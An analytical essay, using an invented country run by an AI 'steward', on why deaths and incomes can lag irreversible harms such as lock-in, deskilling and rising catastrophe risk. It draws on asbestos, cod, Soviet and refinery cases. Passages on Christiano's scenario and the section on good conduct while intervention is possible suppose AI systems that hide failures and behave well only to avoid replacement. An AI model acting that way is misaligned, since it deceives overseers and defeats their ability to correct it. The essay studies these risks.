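# Irreversible harms that outcome data reveals too late under an AI steward

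## Why good results under an AI steward can hide irreversible harm

An AI steward is an AI system, or a group of them, that makes most of a society's important decisions on people's behalf. No such system exists, but researchers who study the long-term effects of AI take the possibility seriously, partly because a steward might do well by the usual standards, such as fewer deaths and higher incomes. Some harms don't show up in these figures until it is too late to undo them, and a few may never show up. Anyone judging a steward's record therefore needs other measures too. Since no steward has a record yet, the evidence for choosing those measures has to come from medicine, industry, fisheries, economics, mathematical models and the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

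Estmark, an invented country of ten million people, is the example throughout. Ten years ago its parliament handed the hospitals, the power grid and the public budget to an AI steward. Since then, yearly deaths have fallen from 100,000 to 85,000, and median household income has risen by a third after inflation. Estmark still holds elections, ministers still sign the laws, and most people are content.

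Outcome indicators, such as deaths and incomes, measure how people are faring now. A lagging indicator moves only after a harm has happened, while a leading indicator moves early enough for someone to prevent it. Whether a measure leads or lags depends on the harm. In an epidemic, the number of people in hospital leads the number of deaths and lags the number of infections. Estmark's death rate is an excellent measure of whether its hospitals are killing people this year. But it lags a harm that builds slowly and strikes late, and it may not move until after the correction window (the time during which people can still reverse a harmful course without unbearable losses) has closed.

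### Three harms in Estmark

Lock-in is a state in which some values, rulers or institutions can no longer change for a very long time. When the steward took over Estmark's budget, officials gave it weights, such as how much an extra year of life for an eighty-year-old counts against a year of schooling for a child. Ten years of pensions, hospital contracts and power stations were planned using those weights. If a new majority wants different weights, the steward will reject the change as unaffordable because it has to honour existing contracts. No ministry still has the staff to write a rival budget, and stopping the steward would stop the pensions. Voters will be as healthy and rich as before, but they will be unable to get the weights they voted for.

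Estmark's hospitals are losing human competence. The steward reads medical scans better than the doctors did, so the doctors stopped reading them. Those who learned to read scans without the steward are now retiring. This is usually called deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, though the younger doctors never learned the skill at all. Deaths stay low as long as the steward works. If it fails, they rise at once, and training replacements takes years.

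The third harm is a growing hazard, which is the chance that a catastrophe occurs in a given year if none has occurred yet. Estmark's steward has joined the regional grids into one and closed the reserve plants that mostly stood idle. Ordinary power cuts have become rarer and bills have fallen, which helps the income figure. Suppose the yearly chance of a national blackout lasting several weeks has meanwhile risen from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Ten years would still most likely pass without such a blackout.

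The figures miss these harms for different reasons. A long blackout, or a breakdown of the steward in a country whose doctors cannot replace it, would eventually raise the death rate. But the death rate doesn't measure lock-in and might never rise because of it, even after a delay.

### How people can lose influence while they prosper

Later papers on this subject keep returning to the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to humans losing influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. Unlike the more familiar scenario in which an AI suddenly seizes control, this process requires neither a plot to take power nor a leap in AI ability.

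Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies and states serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, because economies and states need people in order to run, and the researchers think this implicit influence matters more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour has taken around 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Firms make things people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. States likewise need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Universal schooling came about partly because governments needed an educated workforce, and even a dictator depends on guards who might refuse an order.

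AI could end governments' need for their citizens' work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. An AI that can do nearly all cognitive work leaves them no obvious work to move to. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses ground to one that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. People who believe that a machine will soon do a job also have less reason to train for it, which can speed up the change. In Estmark, nurses and grid engineers could once make the government negotiate by striking, whichever party had won the election, but the government no longer needs their work enough to bargain.

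Two further steps make the loss hard to reverse. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people did. The systems also depend on one another, so repairing one can weaken another. Redistribution is the example most relevant to outcome indicators. Suppose Estmark's incomes have risen because the state pays every household a share of the profits from automated firms. Citizens now depend on these payments, and the state no longer depends on their taxes as it used to. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would have lost their economic hold over the state while the state gained one over them.

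"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks, and fast economic growth may mask the shift. The state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, and still hold elections, though they would decide less and less. The paper compares the cultural effects to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists now produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal within the states they live in.

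In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or supply chains for human goods shrink because there is more money to be made elsewhere. Only at this stage would Estmark's deaths rise and its incomes fall. The paper includes a simplified model of automation in which wages climb at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but on such a path incomes could still be rising shortly before the collapse.

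The argument rests mostly on reasoning from incentives, with some support from history. Kulveit and colleagues note that the implicit kind of influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it, and for the same reason nobody can test their claim directly. Their nearest case is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Such states tend to be more independent of their citizens, which supports the direction of the claim. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect, since rentier states still rely on human officials and soldiers.

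*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could be wrong. If progress stalled while hospitals and ministries still needed staff, much of the implicit influence would survive.

Delegating decisions is not in itself an irreversible harm, either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that humanity could permanently lose its influence while surviving in material comfort, but they require separate evidence for each step from delegation to permanent loss. People who delegate might still have effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Estmark's handover of its budget ten years ago therefore proves little without evidence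 about whether parliament could take it back.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how lost competence might become a cause of lock-in. Each time a decision bypasses people, the institution gets a little worse at making and judging such decisions. Eventually people lack the expertise to contest what the AI decides, even though they keep their votes and formal authority. Estmark's ministries have already lost some of this expertise, as nobody left there can draft a budget.

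No real country is near this point. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that automated systems made a small share of economic choices, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individual people guided most of the rest. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment patterns in real use of language models, links such use to the gradual scenario. But it predicts an intermediate stage in which workers compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki still wrote that many of the extreme scenarios depend on undemonstrated capabilities, or on social conditions that may never arise. It is harder to say exactly how much people have delegated. Kulveit and colleagues want someone to track measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

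### Earlier versions of the argument

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A disaster can meet the second condition without killing anyone, but the damage must be permanent. Bostrom classed even a brutal worldwide tyranny as endurable if it lasted only a decade, because humanity could recover. Estmark is one country, so the closest label in his scheme is a local terminal risk, which covers a population that survives but can never again live the sort of life it aspires to.

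Bostrom called the slow form of existential disaster a whimper, a gradual and irrevocable loss of the things people value. It might take a very long time, but early choices could determine whether it happens. His appendix also distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted. Its share of all resources can keep falling, or its holdings can shrink until it dies out. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment, though Bostrom was writing about a far future in which faster-reproducing minds compete for colonised space.

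Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work against existential risks, because the first error leaves no chance to learn from it. A yearly review of deaths and incomes under a steward is a form of trial and error. It works well for problems like bad hospital managers, but poorly for any harm that parliament gets only one chance to stop.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, adds a reason to doubt the figures themselves. Machine learning improves by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. These goals stand in for harder ones, as reducing reported crime does for preventing crime, or increasing wealth on paper does for increasing real control over resources. An automated police force might lower the number of complaints at first by policing well, and later by suppressing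 complaints and hiding its failures. For a while, people would notice and improve the measures. Eventually that work would become too complex for them and pass to machines that are also optimized for something measurable.

In his account, people really do get richer for a time, and one of the machines' goals is to make people look prosperous. He doubts that everyone would ever agree at one moment that things had gone wrong. He goes further than Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument holds even if every statistic is accurate. In Estmark, the worry applies less to deaths than to satisfaction scores, because deaths are harder to fake, though a steward that also kept the register of deaths should be checked by someone outside.

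In the second half of his post, Christiano describes how a catastrophe could happen. Some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake and behave helpfully only while that serves their aim. Meanwhile, society could come to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. He adds that by fixing small failures promptly, people may prevent the medium-sized ones that would have warned them. Estmark's falling number of power cuts could be an example of this.

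*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the slow decline in the first half of the story is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't claim a decisive objection. In the comments under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that the in-between states are unstable, because people either have fairly trustworthy AI and use it to repair the rest, or have lost the power to reverse course and soon lose nearly everything. Christiano had already written there that the period in which people could still act might look brief to an onlooker. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If Shulman is right, a calm decade like Estmark's would be rare. But deaths and incomes would not become better warnings, because a fast decline would have even less time to show up in yearly statistics.

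### The case for trusting the figures

Helping people stay alive and have enough money is a large part of what government is for. If 15,000 fewer people die each year in Estmark, anyone who proposes removing the steward should give those people a reason. Figures on deaths and incomes are also hard to dispute, whereas "human influence" has no agreed unit, and an official who lost a job to the steward could easily pick an index that makes the steward look dangerous. Not every citizen had a say in the budget before the steward, either. Christiano concedes that the early stages of his story would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and that informed people could honestly disagree about whether things were getting better or worse.

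Kulveit and colleagues expect an automated state to bring some enormous benefits, and they say that relative disempowerment in culture is not obviously bad in itself. They admit that there is often no outside reference point for measuring how well a system serves people. They consider it an open research question how to distinguish helpful use of AI from the displacement of human influence.

Anyone who argues that a steward is causing hidden harm therefore has to acknowledge the gains. Estmark's fall in deaths is real and counts in the steward's favour, and a steward that let deaths rise would be a bad one however much influence people kept. Those who want to act on an early warning also have to show that their measure changes before the harm occurs. Until they do, a solid mortality figure deserves more trust than a speculative index.

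But the objection raises a real dispute about values only about lock-in. Doctors who cannot work unaided and a grid without reserves could cause deaths and reduce incomes in the future, so even someone who values only health and income has reason to look for both problems. On lock-in, Kulveit and colleagues hold that losing the ability to direct resources toward chosen ends would be an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level. Someone who thinks government exists only for welfare can reject that, but would still want a way to replace the steward if its figures turned bad.

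## Comparing when harm shows in the data with when it can still be corrected

The first step in judging a steward's record is to estimate, for each harm, when a response prompted by a given indicator would take effect, and to compare that date with when the harm can no longer be corrected.

Four delays add up between a harm and its correction. First, the indicator has to move. The change then has to grow large enough, or last long enough, to stand out from ordinary variation (detection). Next, people have to agree on the cause (attribution), because few governments will take apart a popular system over an unexplained blip. Finally, the response has to take effect, which takes years for something like medical training.

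If the indicator first moves in year M, and detection, attribution and response take D, A and R years, the response takes effect in year M + D + A + R. If the correction window closes in year C, the margin is C − (M + D + A + R), and a negative margin means the warning comes too late. To avoid a negative margin, the indicator has to move by year C − (D + A + R).

### The sum for Estmark's hospitals

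Estmark is now in year 10 after its handover. The last people able to run the hospitals unaided will retire in year 12, and until then they can teach successors. After that, Estmark would have to rebuild the skill from textbooks and foreign teachers while its hospitals could not stop using the steward, so the correction window closes in year 12.

Suppose mortality worsens from year 11, because the steward sometimes fails and fewer staff can step in. Detection takes three years, attribution one and the response two, so Estmark finishes responding in year 17, five years too late. Mortality would have had to worsen by year 6 to give a usable warning, when the hospitals still had plenty of doctors to cover for the steward.

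Deaths are well recorded, but an increase can still take three years to detect because the yearly count varies by chance. Estmark has about 85,000 deaths a year. Even if each were independent of the others, the count would vary by roughly the square root of that number, about 290. Suppose the failures add 340 deaths a year. A common rule of thumb treats a change as real only if it exceeds twice the chance variation. After two years the excess is 680, below the threshold of about 825. After three years it is 1,020, just above the threshold of about 1,010. In practice detection would probably take longer, because a flu season or a heatwave kills many people at once, and nobody knows exactly how many deaths to expect without the failures.

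Now suppose Estmark tests a sample of its doctors every year with the steward switched off. Their scores start to fall in year 3. Detection takes two years, attribution one and the response two, so the response takes effect in year 8, four years before the window closes. The tests have to start early, because if the first round were in year 10, the same five years would run to year 15, after the window had closed.

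All of these dates are estimates, so an assessor should work with ranges. The closing date is usually the hardest to estimate because it depends on what burden people consider bearable. If Estmark's window might close at any time between year 9 and year 15, the test scores are still early enough and mortality is still too late. If the ranges overlap, the sum cannot show whether an indicator is early enough. Identifying the delay that matters most also helps. Even if officials noticed the rise in deaths at once and agreed on its cause the same day, the two-year response would end in year 13. Better mortality statistics could not save Estmark's hospitals, so Estmark needs either a faster response or a different indicator.

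### Asbestos

All of these delays were long for asbestos. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, starts with the opening of a Canadian mine in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who claimed to be the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. The same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among female asbestos textile workers.

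By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. They could do this without proving the cause to anyone, which removed one of the delays. Britain waited for its first proper health study, published in 1930. Among the 363 workers examined, two-thirds of those employed for 20 years or more had the lung disease asbestosis, compared with none of those employed for less than four. The study probably underestimated the harm because it left out people who had already quit through ill health. Dust regulations followed in 1931, but inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

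The cancers took longer to appear. Lung cancer typically appeared 20 to 25 years after first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. In an American study of insulation workers published in 1964, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, more than three decades after experts had accepted the link and a century after Deane's report.

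The chance to prevent harm from asbestos shrank gradually, as each year of use exposed more people who would fall ill decades later. The Dutch ministry responsible for health expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate, from a study for Greenpeace, that a ban in 1965, when experts agreed on the danger, instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of them. By this rough calculation, some 18,600 people would have been victims even with the earlier ban.

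Falling dust levels made it even harder to attribute harm. Evidence about the risk of any exposure arrived decades later, when factories were cleaner, so a company could say the findings applied only to the earlier, dustier conditions. Nobody could prove otherwise for another 20 to 40 years, and by then the company could give the same reply again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". The problem could be worse with an AI steward, since software changes much faster than factories. If Estmark's doctors turned out in year 14 to have lost a skill, the steward's defenders could blame the version used in year 5.

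Gee and Greenberg also describe asbestos workers who pointed to the healthy retired colleagues at the annual pensioners' party, overlooking those who were absent because they had died. A minister who tours Estmark's wards and is reassured by meeting one impressive old surgeon would make the same mistake.

Asbestos had benefits, including protection from fire. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. The lives saved could already be counted by then, but many of the people asbestos would kill were still well. Anyone who weighs Estmark's 15,000 fewer deaths a year against harms that have not yet appeared faces the same imbalance.

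The case is limited evidence for early indicators, for two reasons. Officials had early signs and did little with them, so a better indicator alone might have changed nothing. The European Environment Agency's book also draws on cases where inaction proved harmful, so it can't be used to estimate how often early warnings turn out to be wrong.

### Northern cod

The asbestos deaths came decades after the exposure. In the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, the catch figures were up to date, but many of them were still misleading about the stock. Fishery managers often judge a stock by the catch rate, the amount of fish a boat lands for a given effort, such as an hour of trawling. The catch rate equals stock size multiplied by catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. If the stock halves while catchability doubles, the catch rate stays the same.

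Northern cod thinned out almost everywhere before Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992, but a few dense patches remained. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* compares the hauls of research vessels from 1981 to 1992. The share of hauls with under 100 kilograms of cod rose from 76 to 97 percent, while the share with 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 percent. The share with more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent until 1992, and then declined to zero. Research vessels sample the whole area, but trawler captains look for the dense patches, so a captain who kept finding them would have seen little change until they were gone.

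The fish may also have moved towards the boats. "Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)" reports that cod became denser in the south as they declined in the north. Every index from the south, including those from scientific surveys, rose while the stock as a whole shrank. Cod caught there in the early 1990s had as many vertebrae as northern fish and produced as much natural antifreeze, which suggests they had come from the north. But "Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod" finds no southward shift. In either case, dense patches of cod could have kept trawlers' catch rates up.

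One set of commercial catch rates did fall early. Inshore crews used traps and gillnets, which stay in place and can't follow the fish. According to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, these crews reported that their catch rates fell by 40 percent in traps and 75 percent in gillnets over the 12 years before the closure. Meanwhile, they had switched to finer mesh and larger traps and left their nets in the water longer. Those changes should have raised the catch, so the fish were probably disappearing faster than the catch rates suggested.

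Identifying the cause was no easier. The water had been unusually cold, and some people hoped that nature was to blame. Hamilton and Haedrich (1999) report that careful analysts found overfishing alone the best explanation, because large areas had stayed warm enough for cod. Cold water might still have contributed by crowding the fish together and making them easier to catch. "Distribution shifts" gives more weight to the climate and to changes in capelin, a small fish that cod eat. Researchers were still arguing about the cause after the fishery had closed.

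Estmark's steward could produce the same pattern without any intent to deceive. Suppose it sends the few doctors who can still work unaided to whichever hospital has a system failure that week. Patients there do well, so the record of each failure looks reassuring. But the number of such doctors keeps falling, until one week the systems at two large hospitals fail together and there are enough doctors for only one. An assessor would learn more by counting these doctors across the whole country, as the research vessels sampled the whole fishing ground. A year's catch is income drawn from a stock of fish, and national wealth accounts apply the same distinction between income and stock to whole economies.

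### When an outcome indicator leads

Outcome indicators sometimes give early warning. In 1976 the French academic Emmanuel Todd predicted the dissolution of the Soviet Union in *La Chute finale* ("The Final Fall"). Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society* quotes his timescale as "ten, twenty or thirty years", and the country broke up in 1991. Few experts had expected it, and Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, treated their failure to foresee it as something social science had to explain. Todd's best-known evidence was a rise in Soviet infant mortality, but TheArticle's *Defeat of the West?* points out that he also used suicide rates, productivity and other figures.

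Soviet infant mortality had fallen for decades, though more slowly from the 1960s. It then rose by 37 percent between 1972 and 1976, according to *Infant mortality in the USSR* (1989). It is unclear how much of this rise was real. In 1981 The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Union notes rise in its infant mortality* reported a Soviet planning official's view that the country was simply collecting better statistics, especially in Central Asia. A letter to The New York Review of Books described the problem as real but temporary, a side effect of rapid progress in living standards and women's freedom.

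*Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union*, a study with data up to 1985, found only weak evidence of any real increase since 1971. The Soviet definitions of a live birth and an infant death made the rate very sensitive to small improvements in registration. If that is correct, Todd may have reached the right conclusion about the country partly because of a change in registration. In the timing sum, detection and attribution had already taken about 14 of the 20 years between the first reported rise and the collapse.

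Other health data are consistent with Todd's conclusion. *Man-made Disaster* uses life expectancy at age 15, which excludes infant deaths. On that measure, the Soviet Union fell further behind western Europe throughout the 1970s and 1980s, with many deaths from heart disease, violence and alcohol. The social and political causes of this poor health may also have contributed to the Soviet collapse.

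One successful forecast cannot establish that infant mortality is an early sign of political collapse, because nobody knows how many similar forecasts failed. A better test covers many countries. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues compared conditions two years before 117 outbreaks of instability, such as civil wars and the fall of democracies, with conditions at the same time in countries in the same region that stayed stable. Their model used four variables, including infant mortality relative to the world average. It classified about 80 percent of cases correctly, and 75 percent when they used data from four years before. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were nearly seven times as high for a country at the 75th percentile of infant mortality as for one at the 25th.

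This supports Todd only in part. The model uses the level of infant mortality, while Todd relied on a rise in it. The type of government mattered more than infant mortality did, and full autocracies, including repressive one-party states, were among the most stable. So the model's main variable would have counted in favour of Soviet stability. The model also gave many false alarms. Goldstone and colleagues ran it year by year for 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data and treating each country in each year as one case. The fifth of cases that it ranked as riskiest included 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but 233 of the 251 cases in that fifth stayed stable.

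Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) later found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that the model had predicted best in that test period and did relatively poorly in more recent years. Even so, infant mortality is still one of only three predictors in the models that Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) built in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* to forecast instability one and two years ahead.

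Todd therefore probably got the country's direction right by more than luck, but his date range of up to thirty years is too wide to plan a response around. His later work offers little help in judging his skill. Dissent's *Decline and Fall?* reviews a book in which he wrote of the breakdown of the American order, a claim that no single event would prove right or wrong.

An outcome indicator can give early warning of a larger harm when both have the same cause and the indicator reacts sooner. Babies die within months when clinics, food supplies or sanitation fail, while a state with the same weaknesses may last for years. Infant mortality therefore rises after the clinics fail but before the state fails. In Estmark, a low rate is probably no longer a sign that the country's political institutions work, because the steward can keep babies alive whatever happens to parliament.

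### Outcome indicators by typical delay

The delays below run from when the harm starts to when the indicator first changes. Detecting the change, attributing it and responding to it takes additional time. Delays without a cited source come from reasoning about the example.

| Outcome indicator | Harm in question | Typical delay before it moves | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant mortality | Political instability | None; a high level tends to come two to four years before | Goldstone and colleagues |
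| Deaths | Sudden failure of hospitals or power | Days to weeks | Estmark |
| Infant mortality | Failing clinics, food supply or sanitation | Months | Reasoning from how quickly infants are affected |
| Trawlers' catch rates | Shrinking fish stock | Around a decade; may hold until the stock collapses | Northern cod, 1981–1992 |
| Lung cancer deaths | Exposure to asbestos | 20 to 25 years | Gee and Greenberg |
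| Mesothelioma deaths | Exposure to asbestos | About 40 years | Gee and Greenberg |
| Deaths | Doctors' loss of unaided skill | No fixed delay; low until the steward fails | Estmark |
| Incomes | Loss of economic influence | No fixed delay; may rise until shortly before a collapse | Simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues |
| Deaths and incomes | Lock-in | May never move | Estmark |

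## What a record without disasters says about the risk of one

Estmark has gone ten years without a national blackout. This is some evidence that the grid is safe, but much weaker evidence than most people would expect. The steward's supporters treat it as proof.

### What ten clean years can rule out

Suppose the chance of a national blackout is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through one year without a blackout is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. If p were 50 percent, ten clean years would be a fluke of about one in a thousand, so the record rules that value out. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives an upper bound of

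p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten years without a national blackout, the bound is 26 percent a year. If many countries each ran that risk, about one in twenty would still have a clean record after ten years, and Estmark could be one of them. A century without a blackout would lower the bound to 3 percent. Estmark would need about 3,000 clean years to lower it to 0.1 percent, the annual risk it ran before the steward linked the regional grids.

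When n cases pass without a disaster, the upper bound on the risk per case is close to 3/n, provided n is at least about 30. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, give the example of a hospital that puts low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The true risk could still be as high as 3 percent per patient. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this when they claimed no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

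The bound is a worst case, not a best guess, but zero is a poor guess too. Quigley and colleagues suggest 2/(5n), which gives 4 percent a year for Estmark's ten years. They also warn that combining several bounds adds to the pessimism. Suppose parliament fears four different catastrophes, none of which has happened. Adding four bounds of 26 percent gives 104 percent, but a probability can't exceed 100 percent. Because Estmark's ten years were free of all four, the bound on the chance of at least one of them in a year is also 26 percent.

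Cautious bounds can also lead to bad decisions, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. If Estmark's parliament budgeted for a 26 percent risk of a national blackout, it might spend so much on reserve plants that it neglected its hospitals. The paper recommends starting from what people already know about the risk (in Bayesian statistics, an informative prior) and updating it with the record. Assuming no prior knowledge is no safer, because the estimate depends on how that assumption is made. After ten years without a blackout, one standard method gives an average estimate of about 8 percent a year and another gives about 4.5 percent.

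Suppose instead that engineers know of one such blackout in 200 years of running similar grids. Their estimate starts at 0.5 percent a year, and Estmark's ten clean years lower it only to 0.48 percent. The estimate then depends almost entirely on whether those grids resemble one run by an AI steward. The same question applies to Estmark's own record. If the steward received a major software update in year 8, only the last two years describe the current system, and two clean years give an upper bound of 78 percent a year. The earlier years are still some evidence if the update changed little, but someone has to justify that assumption.

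### When the risk is growing

The formula assumes a constant risk. If the risk is growing, a clean record is even less informative, because most of it comes from the years when the risk was low.

Suppose the yearly chance of a national blackout is 0.1 percent for the first three years, 0.2 percent for the next three, and keeps doubling every three years. By year 10 it is 0.8 percent, close to the rise assumed for Estmark in the first section. The table compares this with a risk that stays at 0.1 percent.

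| End of year | Yearly risk, if doubling | Chance of a clean record, if doubling | Chance of a clean record, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 97% | 99% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 91% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 72% | 98% |
| 25 | 26% | 33% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 51% | 2% | 97% |

After ten years the two cases look almost the same. Someone who thought them equally likely at the handover should still put the chance that the risk is doubling at 49.5 percent after ten years without a blackout, and at 42 percent after twenty. But if the risk is doubling, a country that reaches year 20 without a blackout has a 97 percent chance of one in the following decade.

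Real hazards may not follow this curve. If the cause is a shrinking reserve, the risk might level off after the last reserve plant has closed. But officials can't tell from a clean record whether that has happened, so they would have to check the reserve itself.

### Records that nobody survives to read

These calculations assume that someone will be there to read the record whatever happens, which is false for a catastrophe that kills everyone. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which discusses disasters that could destroy the planet, points out that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far.

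*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model. In a version with round numbers, a disaster strikes 50 of 100 inhabited planets and kills everyone on 45 of them. Observers remain on the 50 planets it missed and the five that had survivors. Only five of these 55 populations, or 9 percent, find the disaster in their past, although it struck half of all the planets. Populations that estimated the risk from their own history would be far too confident. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom developed this idea in 2010 and called it the anthropic shadow.

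It is disputed whether survivors should correct for this. In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, yet he has good reason to think they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, people were more likely to survive if the risk was low, so survivors can treat their clean record as evidence of low risk. The disagreement is about whether people should reason as if they might not have survived. If they should, as the story suggests, the record counts as ordinary evidence, and ten years without a disaster gives a bound of 26 percent.

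The dispute therefore matters most for human extinction, since a lesser disaster, such as a national blackout, would leave plenty of people to record it. A milder version of the problem could mislead a country deciding whether to copy Estmark, because countries whose stewards failed badly might no longer publish statistics. "How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?" proposes a bound that avoids the selection effect, but only for cosmic catastrophes, so it would not help anyone judge a steward.

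### Good conduct while someone can intervene

The other weakness applies even to small failures. Throughout its clean decade, Estmark's steward worked under officials who might have replaced it. If it behaved well only to avoid being replaced, like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's story, its record would look the same as that of a steward with the aims people want.

In the formula, n should count only years under a steward that nobody can stop. Estmark has no experience of this, so n is zero and its record can't rule out any level of risk. Estmark can't get that experience safely, because the only complete test would be to give up the ability to stop the steward.

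A steward could also get worse without any hidden aim. Sienicki and Sienicki mention distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. They keep evidence about existing systems separate from extrapolation to future ones. For ten years, ministers in Estmark may have sent back the occasional foolish budget line. If they stop checking, the steward's mistakes will start to reach the public, even though its software hasn't changed.

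### What near misses add

Precursor events are near misses or small failures that share causes with a catastrophe. They are more common than catastrophes, so a change in their number shows up sooner. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is roughly the number of precursors in a year multiplied by the share that turn into catastrophes.

Suppose Estmark's engineers log every occasion when one more failure would have blacked out the whole country, and one in 2,000 of these occasions does end in a national blackout. In the first three years they log two a year, so the yearly risk of a national blackout is 0.1 percent. If that risk doubles every three years because these occasions are becoming more frequent, the engineers log four a year in years 4 to 6. That is 12 in total, compared with six at the old rate. By the rule of thumb used earlier for hospital deaths, a count above about 11 is unlikely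 to be chance. The engineers would therefore notice the rise by the end of year 6, even though there was a 99 percent chance of having had no national blackout by then.

In practice nobody would know the figure of one in 2,000, because Estmark has never had a national blackout. The engineers could still see the risk rising if the share of near misses that spread into a blackout stayed about the same, but they could not say how high the risk was. That share might also change. If the steward prevents more near misses but has closed the reserve plants, the remaining near misses are more likely to spread, and their number could fall while the risk rises.

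Choosing which events to count is the harder problem. Ordinary power cuts in Estmark have become rarer, but many of them happen when storms bring down local lines. Such cuts have little to do with the failure of a regional grid, so their decline is no reason to expect fewer national blackouts. An American oil refinery made a similar mistake with its injury rate.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a processing unit. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower without draining any. The tower's gauge covered only part of the bottom three metres, and it showed the level falling while the liquid rose to about 48 metres. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. A truck's idling engine probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people,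 all of them in or near temporary office trailers, and injured another 180.

The most detailed account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report. It distinguishes personal safety (accidents such as falls) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions). BP measured and rewarded mainly personal safety. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a senior executive that the injury rate was the "best ever". That rate counted a death the same as any other recordable injury.

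Process safety was getting worse. Escapes of dangerous material from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this figure but did not use it to manage the refinery. The share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager said the decline began when BP dropped this measure from the bonus formula. Accidents killed three workers in 2004. Executives considered stepping in but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

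The unit that exploded had also had eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, three of which did not appear in any BP database. The Board's documents differ on how many BP investigated. According to the report's summary, BP investigated none. According to the main text, it investigated two as safety incidents, and a press release from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) puts the number at three. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. The computer system recorded this every time, but no manager reviewed the data.

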